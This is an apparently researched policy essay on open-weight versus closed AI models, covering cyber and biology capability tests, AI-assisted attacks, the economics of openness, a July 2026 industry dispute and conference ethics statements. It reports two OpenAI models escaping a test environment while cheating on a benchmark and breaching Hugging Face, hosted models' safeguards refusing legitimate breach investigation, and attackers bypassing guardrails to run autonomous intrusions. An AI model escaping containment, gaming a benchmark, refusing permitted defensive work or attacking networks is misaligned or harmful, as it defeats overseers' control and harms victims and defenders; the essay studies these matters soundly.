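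The institute used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a software flaw or breaking encryption. A technically minded beginner could do 18 of them, and eight usually require at least ten years of experience. Each model had five tries at every task. The second is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model must take over by itself from an initial point of access. The main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model generally made ten attempts.

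The table gives the July results and a later one from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used newer ranges with stronger defenses.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
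| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Three newer ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

The gap in July was therefore 4 to 7 months. It had been 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Using different tests, Barry finds a similar gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

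Open-weight models have become much more capable, but it is less certain that the gap has narrowed. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much more the leading model can do, since ability sometimes rises in jumps. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made such a jump in April 2026, and in July nobody knew whether open-weight models would soon do the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now reached that level. According to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, it completed the attack on one of the newer ranges in 3 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for Mythos 5. These are too few attempts to show which model is better, but they put the two at a similar level.

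Closed models have moved further ahead. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK institute's counterpart, also rated the model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

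Kimi K3, released a month later, did better. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, however, it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest closed models did so for about half of the flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on another set of long attack tasks. Every publicly tested model scored zero on that set at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since solved some too, though still less reliably than the best closed models.

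Anyone with enough hardware can now download and run a model that, once it has initial access, sometimes takes over a small, weakly protected network without human help. Real networks may be harder to take over, because The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for triggering alarms, and a deliberately built attack route. The newer ranges include basic protections such as antivirus software, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on them partly address this objection.

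Such tests may also understate what openness gives an attacker. In the American and joint tests, testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. Kimi K3.1 Pro, also open-weight, refused none of the UK institute's tasks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*), and each successful attack cost about $42. An attacker who cannot get unrestricted access to the best closed model may therefore find an open-weight one more useful, even if it scores lower.

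AISI regards the four-to-seven-month gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download the same ability. The gap is about as long as the 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated to be best. But it only helps organizations that have access to the closed model and use it promptly.

### Real attacks with open tools and hosted models

The best-known attack with openly published AI tools struck Taiwan's government in July 2026. The Israeli security company Dream found an online archive of almost 1,400 files the attackers had used, and described the operation in August. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, up to eight AI agents worked in parallel in each of twelve waves over about four days. They mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and copied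 more than 2,500 personnel records.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack from overseas. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) quotes a statement in which the ministry said the hackers had combined ordinary methods with AI agents, including OpenClaw. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that, according to the ministry, the affected bodies successfully handled the incident. Outside experts suspect Chinese hackers, but neither the ministry nor Dream has confirmed this.

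Both the harm in this case and the use of published tools are documented, but the case is better evidence about open code than about open weights. The two tools that Dream identified, OpenClaw and Hermes, are agent frameworks, which are programs that connect a language model to other software and keep it working through a long task. They can use either a downloaded model or a hosted one. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* refers to "open-source artificial intelligence models" but names only the frameworks. Dream also found that the attackers had to get around safety guardrails, which they would hardly have needed to do with an open-weight model whose safeguards someone had already removed.

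It also doesn't show novices becoming capable. Dream stressed that a system like this takes careful adjustment and more work than running a model. A group with those skills could perhaps have written its own framework or used a hosted one, though the free tools presumably saved it time.

The role of openness is just as unclear in other attacks. Trend Micro tracked a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025, and January 4, 2026, with help from an AI agent. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the log of an agent that selected targets and launched attacks after a single human prompt, until ordinary good configuration stopped it. To learn anything about openness from such cases, investigators would have to identify the model and find out how the attacker got access to it.

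Attackers use hosted models too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that had used Claude for much of the work, and said it had stopped the operation. It was the first known campaign of its kind, though CyberScoop notes that it still required a lot of human work. A capable group could carry out a largely automated attack without downloading a model. Hosted models also required no expensive hardware and were the better tools at the time, when open-weight models were further behind.

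Anthropic could spot and stop the campaign because it hosted the model, but hosting also biases the record of misuse. A company that hosts its model can search its logs for abuse and publish what it finds, while nobody keeps such logs for thousands of private copies of an open-weight model. Dream learned what had happened in Taiwan from files the attackers had left online. Published incidents therefore probably understate the misuse of open-weight models, so we cannot tell by counting them which kind of access does more harm.

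In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe forecasts a black market in access to openly released models. Attackers who used hosted models had to worry that the logs would later expose their methods and targets, and Saxe thinks this limited their use of AI agents. GLM-5.2 removes that worry because it can work through long tasks and anyone with eight H200 processors can run it privately. Those processors would cost about $250,000 at the early 2025 price that Solaiman and colleagues gave, which is too much for most petty criminals. But Saxe expects others to run such models and sell access to them, much as they now sell malware and stolen passwords. Customers could use the models for fraud and long-running scams as well as break-ins.

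The forecast is plausible for organized groups, which have the money and much to hide. But Saxe gives no figures for how many attackers the logs had deterred. Sellers advertising private copies of GLM-5.2 would be good evidence for the forecast, and attacks traced to those copies would be better. Saxe argues for giving defenders the strongest models sooner rather than restricting models further. Open-weight models already give defenders some help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a recent breach because safeguards on American models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

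### Help with biological weapons

Biological risk involves two kinds of AI. Specialized tools can, for example, design new proteins or predict how a mutation will affect a virus. General language models can explain laboratory work to untrained people. Many of the specialized tools are open, and the evidence about them is mostly surveys.

The most detailed survey is an index by RAND, an American research organization, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that researchers found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, shortlisted 367, and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. They rated each on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 in the category of highest concern and another 15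 as needing a case-by-case assessment.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component. BISI's figure of 61.5% for fully open tools comes from this index and represents eight of the 13 tools in the highest-concern category. Because availability counts toward the rating, open tools are more likely to be placed in that category. The figure therefore partly reflects the scoring method and cannot show that dangerous tools are more likely than others to be open.

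Few such tools have safeguards (BISI's figure is 3%), but withholding one may not achieve much. Zakaria notes that developers can build many of them with modest computing power and public data, so other groups could produce a similar tool.

Experts have shown that the underlying capabilities are real. Zakaria describes researchers who used AI to design complete genomes of viruses that attack bacteria, then produced working viruses. Microsoft researchers found that some AI-designed proteins could escape the checks DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, which led to better checks. Specialists did this work, and neither project is evidence of what an untrained person could achieve.

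AI agents may reduce the expertise needed to use these tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that agents can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. It also warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools using public papers, data and software. If so, keeping a tool closed would offer less protection than it does now when enough of its method is public.

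The best test of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory used hosted models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to ordinary internet access and 77 to the same access plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

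Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference, but with so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Participants with AI showed signs of a smaller benefit. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range (0.74 to 2.62) includes no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

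These results are less alarming than those of many earlier studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites controlled studies and new benchmarks suggesting that AI can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, although larger studies still need to confirm this. Hong and colleagues point out that most earlier public studies had people plan experiments or look up information. Their own trial suggests that good written advice often doesn't get a beginner through the physical work.

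The trial provides only limited evidence about openness. The models ran without their safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests), so participants had help closer to what an unrestricted open-weight model would give. The models also dated from mid-2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so people can probably now download a better model than the participants used. To isolate the effect of openness, researchers could repeat the trial with an open-weight model for one group, a hosted model with its normal safeguards for another, and only the internet for a third.

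There is some reason to expect a difference between the first two groups. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. But the test did not measure whether the answers were correct, and wrong answers would be little help to someone trying to make a weapon.

Even a clear result for beginners would not cover other attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, criticizes developers' safety assessments because they often do not specify whose abilities they are testing. A trial with undergraduates cannot measure the benefit to an experienced biologist, who does not need help with basic laboratory skills but might gain a lot from an open design tool.

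## What is lost when research and models are closed

Closing research and models means losing the benefits of openness, so proof of serious harm would not by itself settle whether a release should go ahead. The best policy in Commey's model depended heavily on the assumed size of those benefits, few of which economists have measured. *Beyond the Binary* found so little research on what open-weight models add to the economy that it used figures for related things, such as a 2024 estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Researchers now have some direct data on prices and usage, but the rest of the case for openness relies on reasoning and individual incidents.

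### Checking results and studying models

Researchers with only hosted access see the text a model produces and little else. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and many experiments compare the probabilities of two particular answers, including answers the model would rarely give. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that no closed model since the early GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 is known to let users look up the probabilities of words they choose, and that no closed model is known to reveal its internal calculations.

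Anyone who has a model's weights can compare it properly with other models and answer many questions about how it arrives at its output. Answering questions about how the training data shaped the model's behavior often also requires that data, or copies of the model saved during training. Most open-weight releases include neither, so they restore only part of what science loses when models are closed.

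Safety researchers use the same access. Tse and colleagues point out that testers can attack an open-weight model with the tools a real attacker would use, and can check its developer's safety claims for themselves. A developer could allow much of this work without publishing anything, by letting selected researchers examine a hosted model's internal calculations. But the developer would choose its own examiners and could end their access at any time. Developers also retire hosted models. OpenAI has retired GPT-3, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments that relied on it.

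It is unclear how much safety research would stop without open weights, because companies can study their own models and nobody seems to have counted the findings outsiders could have made only with weights. It is more certain that independent checking would suffer.

### Running a model without its developer

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to another company, and the model keeps working when the internet connection fails. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a rescue drone or a self-driving car may be unable to wait even a few tens of milliseconds for an answer from a distant data center.

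A government can cut off users of hosted models. On June 12, 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models, over security concerns. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the order about three weeks later but kept the right to reimpose it. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". No government could do the same to copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so a foreign hospital would keep its access, but so would a criminal.

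Most customers could not make much use of the weights on their own. Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, compares two Chinese releases in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* and notes that customers would need processors, specialist staff and ways to test and monitor the model. Banks and public bodies often also want a supplier they can hold legally responsible. Customers without these resources can still benefit indirectly, because many companies host the same open-weight model and customers can switch between them. However, running a model locally does not remove any bias or security flaw that its developer trained into it.

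### Lower prices and more competition

When anyone may host a model, the hosts compete and the price falls toward the cost of the computing. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared open and closed models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. OpenRouter's traffic was just under 1% of the market. Open models cost about 84% less than closed ones, weighted by usage, and typically matched the best closed models within three to six months. Yet closed models handled 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes) and earned over 95% of the revenue.

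Nagle and Yue looked for customers who had chosen a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on standard tests. They estimated that if all these customers had switched, and the rest of the market behaved like OpenRouter, customers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. Other ways of extrapolating from OpenRouter to the whole market gave estimates between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

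This estimate, which supporters of openness cite, measures savings that customers passed up, not what they would have lost if the models had been closed. Nagle and Yue estimate that closed models would have left existing users of open models worse off by only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This figure is incomplete because it leaves out models that people run or alter themselves, and closed models might have cost more without competition from open ones. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, an open-source organization that campaigns for open models.

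The estimate is out of date as well, because usage has changed enormously since 2025. Taboga gives these figures for OpenRouter:

| Week beginning | Tokens, all models | Tokens, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Share of the four companies' closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
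| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Open models, along with other companies' closed ones, accounted for most of the growth in 2026. Closing the open models would now cause a much greater loss than Nagle and Yue estimated for 2025. But the four companies' closed models also grew, handling almost forty times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025. These companies probably also keep a larger share of the money than of the tokens. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter traffic, found that customers used closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for cheap work in bulk, and that price had little to do with how much people used a model.

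Open models are not always much cheaper than closed ones. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, its hosted version cost $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's comparable model. Kimi K3 had a much smaller price advantage in July 2026. Running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, compared with $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 for the weaker open-weight GLM-5.2.

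Closed developers can object that open ones save money by copying them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Moonshot AI has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3, and no court has ruled on the accusation. If the accusation is true, some of the savings from open models depend on research that closed developers paid for, and those developers may invest less if they cannot recover the cost. There is no sign of that yet. Investment in AI processors has kept growing, and Taboga reports that NVIDIA's quarterly revenue reached $82 billion in the spring of 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier.

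### Defenders who cannot get help from a closed model

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is the best example of a defender who needed an open-weight model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) recounts that the intruders were two closed OpenAI models, which had escaped from a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Claude Fable to help investigate, but according to the company's account, quoted by Brookings, their safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one." Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which helped it work out how the intrusion had happened.

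This shows that safeguards on hosted models can block urgent defensive work, but not how often they do. Developers could solve much of the problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version. The United States let a small group of American cybersecurity companies use Mythos 5 while wider restrictions were still in force. But vetting takes time, and a small foreign company may never get approval. Attackers can also download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did.

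Defenders also need open-weight models for code so confidential that they cannot send it to an outside company. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) says these models could realistically help sort possible flaws and draft patches, but warns that running them moves the expense to computing and staff. A weaker model may also raise more false alarms, which people have to check.

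### Power in a few companies

If only a few companies have the strongest models, those companies decide who may use them and for what. A fault or break-in at one company could also affect everyone who relies on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this argument even though its subject is safety. It warns that some models could be severely misused if developers published their weights, and that others could concentrate a great deal of power if developers kept them closed.

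Open weights may move power without spreading it very widely. Taboga argues that they shift profits toward whoever owns what a model needs, such as data centers, existing customers and popular software. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Large cloud companies can host anyone's open-weight model, so they stand to gain no matter who trains the best one.

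The effects of closure also depend on who closes their models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. If only American developers stopped publishing weights, many universities and small companies would presumably build on Chinese models. That would give Chinese developers more influence without making open models any less available.

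### Bostrom's argument about speed and competition

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how openness, mainly the prompt publication of code and ideas, would affect the arrival of AI far more capable than people. He expected benefits in the short run, because code costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use it.

The effect on the speed of research is harder to predict. Researchers who share ideas avoid duplicating work, but companies may spend less on research if competitors can use the results for free. They would still have reasons to publish, such as attracting talented staff who want a public reputation. Bostrom's best guess was that one laboratory's decision to be more open would speed up progress, while a general rule requiring openness could speed it up or slow it down.

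The main worry about openness was competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come from computing power and data, so the leader is only slightly ahead. Suppose the leader needs six more months to make a finished system safe. It can take them if it has a two-year lead, but if its lead is only one month, it would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. A precaution that makes the system slower creates the same problem. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate precautions.

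Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. Close competition makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and preventing this was one of OpenAI's original reasons for openness. Outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because developers get plenty of feedback on how capable their system is and can more easily deceive themselves about how safe it is. Bostrom considered openness about safety methods almost entirely good. A laboratory could publish while advanced AI was still distant and stop later, but if it can stop whenever it likes, its early openness does not guarantee that it will eventually share the benefits.

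Competition has become as tight as Bostrom feared. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of Kimi K3. There are signs that this competition is putting pressure on safety. Williams and colleagues found that some developers' policies allow a company to lower its safeguards when a competitor has already released something equally dangerous. On July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) describes their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with AI systems that speed up AI research.

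It is much less clear that openness caused this close competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete very closely even though none of them publishes the weights of its best models. Staff can also carry ideas between companies, and a rival may learn from a hosted model through distillation. All of these companies built on openly published research, so earlier openness probably helped bring them close together. But nobody can observe how the field would have developed in secret, so we cannot tell how much openness contributed to this or sped up progress. The fear that openness would discourage investment looks wrong so far, at least for the partial openness of recent years. Moonshot AI's trouble in serving its customers fits Bostrom's prediction that computing power would matter more as knowledge spread.

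### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and American officials were soon considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a group led by NVIDIA and Microsoft published an open letter supporting open-weight models. The original version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and the list kept growing. Willison counted 235 signatories on August 2, and the updated version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gives more than 270 as of August 3.

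The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and altered copies are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find and fix more problems than a few companies can. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

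They ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a common technique, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little for security, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to misuse them and the danger from an authoritarian government's own AI does not depend on what American businesses use. He instead proposed tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and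 mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition, but disagreed about security. Amodei doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to develop and distribute.

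As written, the two positions are closer than the publicity around them suggested. The letter opposes a ban that Amodei does not want, and it never mentions mandatory testing. The two positions would conflict if a powerful open-weight model failed a test. Its developer could not fix the problem after release, so a failed test might amount to a ban on publishing that model. Amodei's statement does not specify how capable a model must be to require testing, or what result would block its release. These details would determine how much open publication the proposal allows.

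### Who stands to gain

Axios observes that one can often predict a company's view of open-weight models from how it makes money. NVIDIA sells processors to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it profits when more models are in use. Cloud companies can rent out machines to run them. Mistral, Reflection and other developers of open-weight models need the freedom to publish, and many of the startups that signed the letter build their products on such models.

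OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell hosted access, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public in July. Strong free alternatives could force them to lower their prices, so limits on open models would protect them. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was ever the goal. The reply does support controls on chips and distillation, which would also help Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors. Chip controls would reduce NVIDIA's sales.

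These interests do not explain everything. OpenAI and Google signed a letter that seems to go against their main business, although both also publish smaller open-weight models. Open-weight releases can also hurt other developers of open-weight models. Between July 15 and 17, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI (Z.AI) and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while NVIDIA's fell by less than 5%. Taboga cautions that other news was also moving the markets. A company's argument may be sound even if the company would profit from it, but companies' estimates of the risks and benefits deserve more suspicion than work by people with no financial stake.

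### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is about facts that researchers could check. They could find out whether outsiders who study open weights develop new safeguards faster than others learn to remove the existing ones, and whether limits on American models lead users to switch to Chinese ones. Amodei wants testing before release to settle whether open models are more dangerous. Such tests can show what a model can do, and for open-weight models the Singapore Consensus recommends also measuring what the model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. But tests of a model cannot show how quickly hospitals will install security updates or how many people will attempt an attack, and both affect whether attackers or defenders gain more.

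People would still disagree even if they accepted the same facts. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test before they publish. Waiting for demonstrated harm means somebody may be hurt first by a model that nobody can withdraw, but testing first may delay or block a useful model because of a danger that never occurs. People also differ on how much risk of a rare disaster they would accept to keep a few companies from controlling a powerful technology.

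Bostrom noted that people also differ in how much weight they give to future generations relative to people alive today. Faster progress might bring cures in time to save people who would otherwise die. Someone who gives future generations equal weight has less reason to hurry and more reason to avoid a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing.

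## Ethics sections in papers and whether ethics review changes what is released

Leading AI conferences already check papers for possible harm before accepting them, though these checks are far less thorough than the safety testing Amodei wants for models. Authors have to consider what harm their work could do, and they often discuss it, and what they did about it, in an ethics statement. Reviewers can put a formal ethics flag on a submission that raises an ethical concern, and an ethics specialist may then look at the paper. Researchers' careers depend heavily on these conferences, so such rules could in principle affect what people release. So far there is much better evidence that the rules affect what authors write than that they affect what authors release.

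### From a 2018 proposal to a rule at NeurIPS

Computer scientists usually open a paper by describing the good their work could do, and often never mention the harm. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first posted in March 2018, proposed that peer reviewers require papers and grant applications to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to support their claims with evidence. As a rough starting point, they would have to discuss any relevant harm that had already received a lot of media coverage.

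Hecht and colleagues did not want to block papers. If a project seemed likely to do more harm than good, the researchers would first suggest laws or other technologies that might make it beneficial overall. If those would not be enough, reviewers would be very critical of a grant application, since taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them, but conferences would still publish a paper. Researchers who repeatedly chose harmful projects would later find it harder to get a job or a promotion, as plagiarists do.

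In their proposal, Hecht and colleagues anticipated two objections that people still raise. The first is that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. Hecht and colleagues replied that authors already predict benefits, and that many harms are just as easy to foresee. The second is that authors would paste the same empty paragraph into every paper. Hecht and colleagues thought this would probably happen in some cases, but that it was still better than saying nothing.

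In 2020, NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea by requiring every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. The section did not count toward the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could write that it did not apply.

The conference also introduced ethics review. Technical reviewers could flag a paper, and a group of ethics advisers assessed it if it was otherwise strong. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that 13 papers reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions, such as rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic dataset. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, objected that outsiders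 could not see the criteria for the four rejections. A rejection also did not stop anyone from posting the paper and its code online.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after a year because, its organizers said, authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) describes the checklist that replaced it. Authors had to answer "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" They could put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted toward the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page to compensate, though authors could use that page for other content.

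### What a statement is supposed to do

Prunkl and colleagues criticized NeurIPS for never explaining exactly what the statements were for. People who support them generally have three purposes in mind:

- Making authors think. Someone who has to write about misuse may notice a danger and change the project.
- Warning readers. Other researchers can work on defenses, and lawmakers get more time to respond.
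- Justifying the release. Authors explain why publishing does more good than harm, and what they have decided to hold back.

A statement can serve one of these purposes and fail at the others. Spending an hour thinking about bias may be good for an author even if the resulting paragraph is useless to everyone else. A statement that justifies a release has to be much more specific, covering marginal risk and explaining how the authors' release choices affect it.

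Here is an invented example of an empty statement, for a model that copies voices:

> Our work could have both positive and negative effects on society. As with any technology, malicious actors could misuse it. We encourage everyone to use our model responsibly.

This is an invented example of a statement that would inform a decision about releasing the same model:

> Our model copies a voice from five seconds of speech. The best free tool needs two minutes, so the main new danger is fraud against people whose voices are available only in short clips, such as voicemail greetings. We are publishing this paper and our test results, but not the weights. Researchers can apply to use the model on our university's servers. In March we warned four banks that identify customers by voice, and two have since stopped doing so. A skilled team could rebuild the model from this paper for about $30,000,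 and we have no way to prevent that. We will reconsider publishing the weights if someone else releases a comparable model.

The empty statement would fit almost any paper. Reviewers could check most of the claims in the longer statement and argue with its conclusions. They might ask whether the free tool really needs two minutes of speech, or whether the paper should leave out a detail that makes the model cheap to rebuild. Its authors also admit that they cannot remove one danger, which readers need to know about.

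Authors have reasons to avoid that kind of candor. Prunkl and colleagues point out that a company may fear lawsuits or lost sales if its staff describe serious risks, so authors may prefer to write about minor ones. Readers may then feel safer than they should. The effects of a general method are also hard to predict, even for social scientists who specialize in such predictions, and few computer scientists are trained to make them.

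### What researchers wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 conference. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, a few by writing only "Not applicable". A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers. The statements used words for benefits more often than words for harms, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure of balance.

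Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements. Efficiency was the most common subject (30% of statements), followed by bias (24%), robustness (21%) and privacy (19%). Efficiency and robustness are mainly technical merits, and authors did not always explain how they would affect anyone outside the field. Only 6% discussed effects on the media, such as fake news and deepfakes.

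Many statements were too general to act on. Some authors repeated the official wording for theoretical work and wrote that theirs "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." One paper described the benefits of its method at length, then briefly conceded that all methods of that type run "the risk of being applied to military activities."

Others argued that their work was unlikely to make misuse easier because it only improved an existing technique. This claim about marginal risk may well be true, but readers can only judge it if the authors also explain what the older technique could do and how big the improvement is.

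Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted authors' recommendations for reducing harm into categories such as safer use, fairness, privacy and energy use. None was about withholding code or a model. About a quarter of the statements indicated who should act, often someone other than the authors, such as the government or the companies that would use the method.

Researchers also wrote the statements quickly and late. In a survey of 50 researchers that both analyses cite, most had spent less than two hours on theirs. The statements were late partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement early in 2020, when many projects were already well underway.

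Some authors took the task much more seriously. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words long and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. But if Leahy was right that nearly all the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper, even a thorough discussion of a model's dangers may not cover the dangers of publishing the paper.

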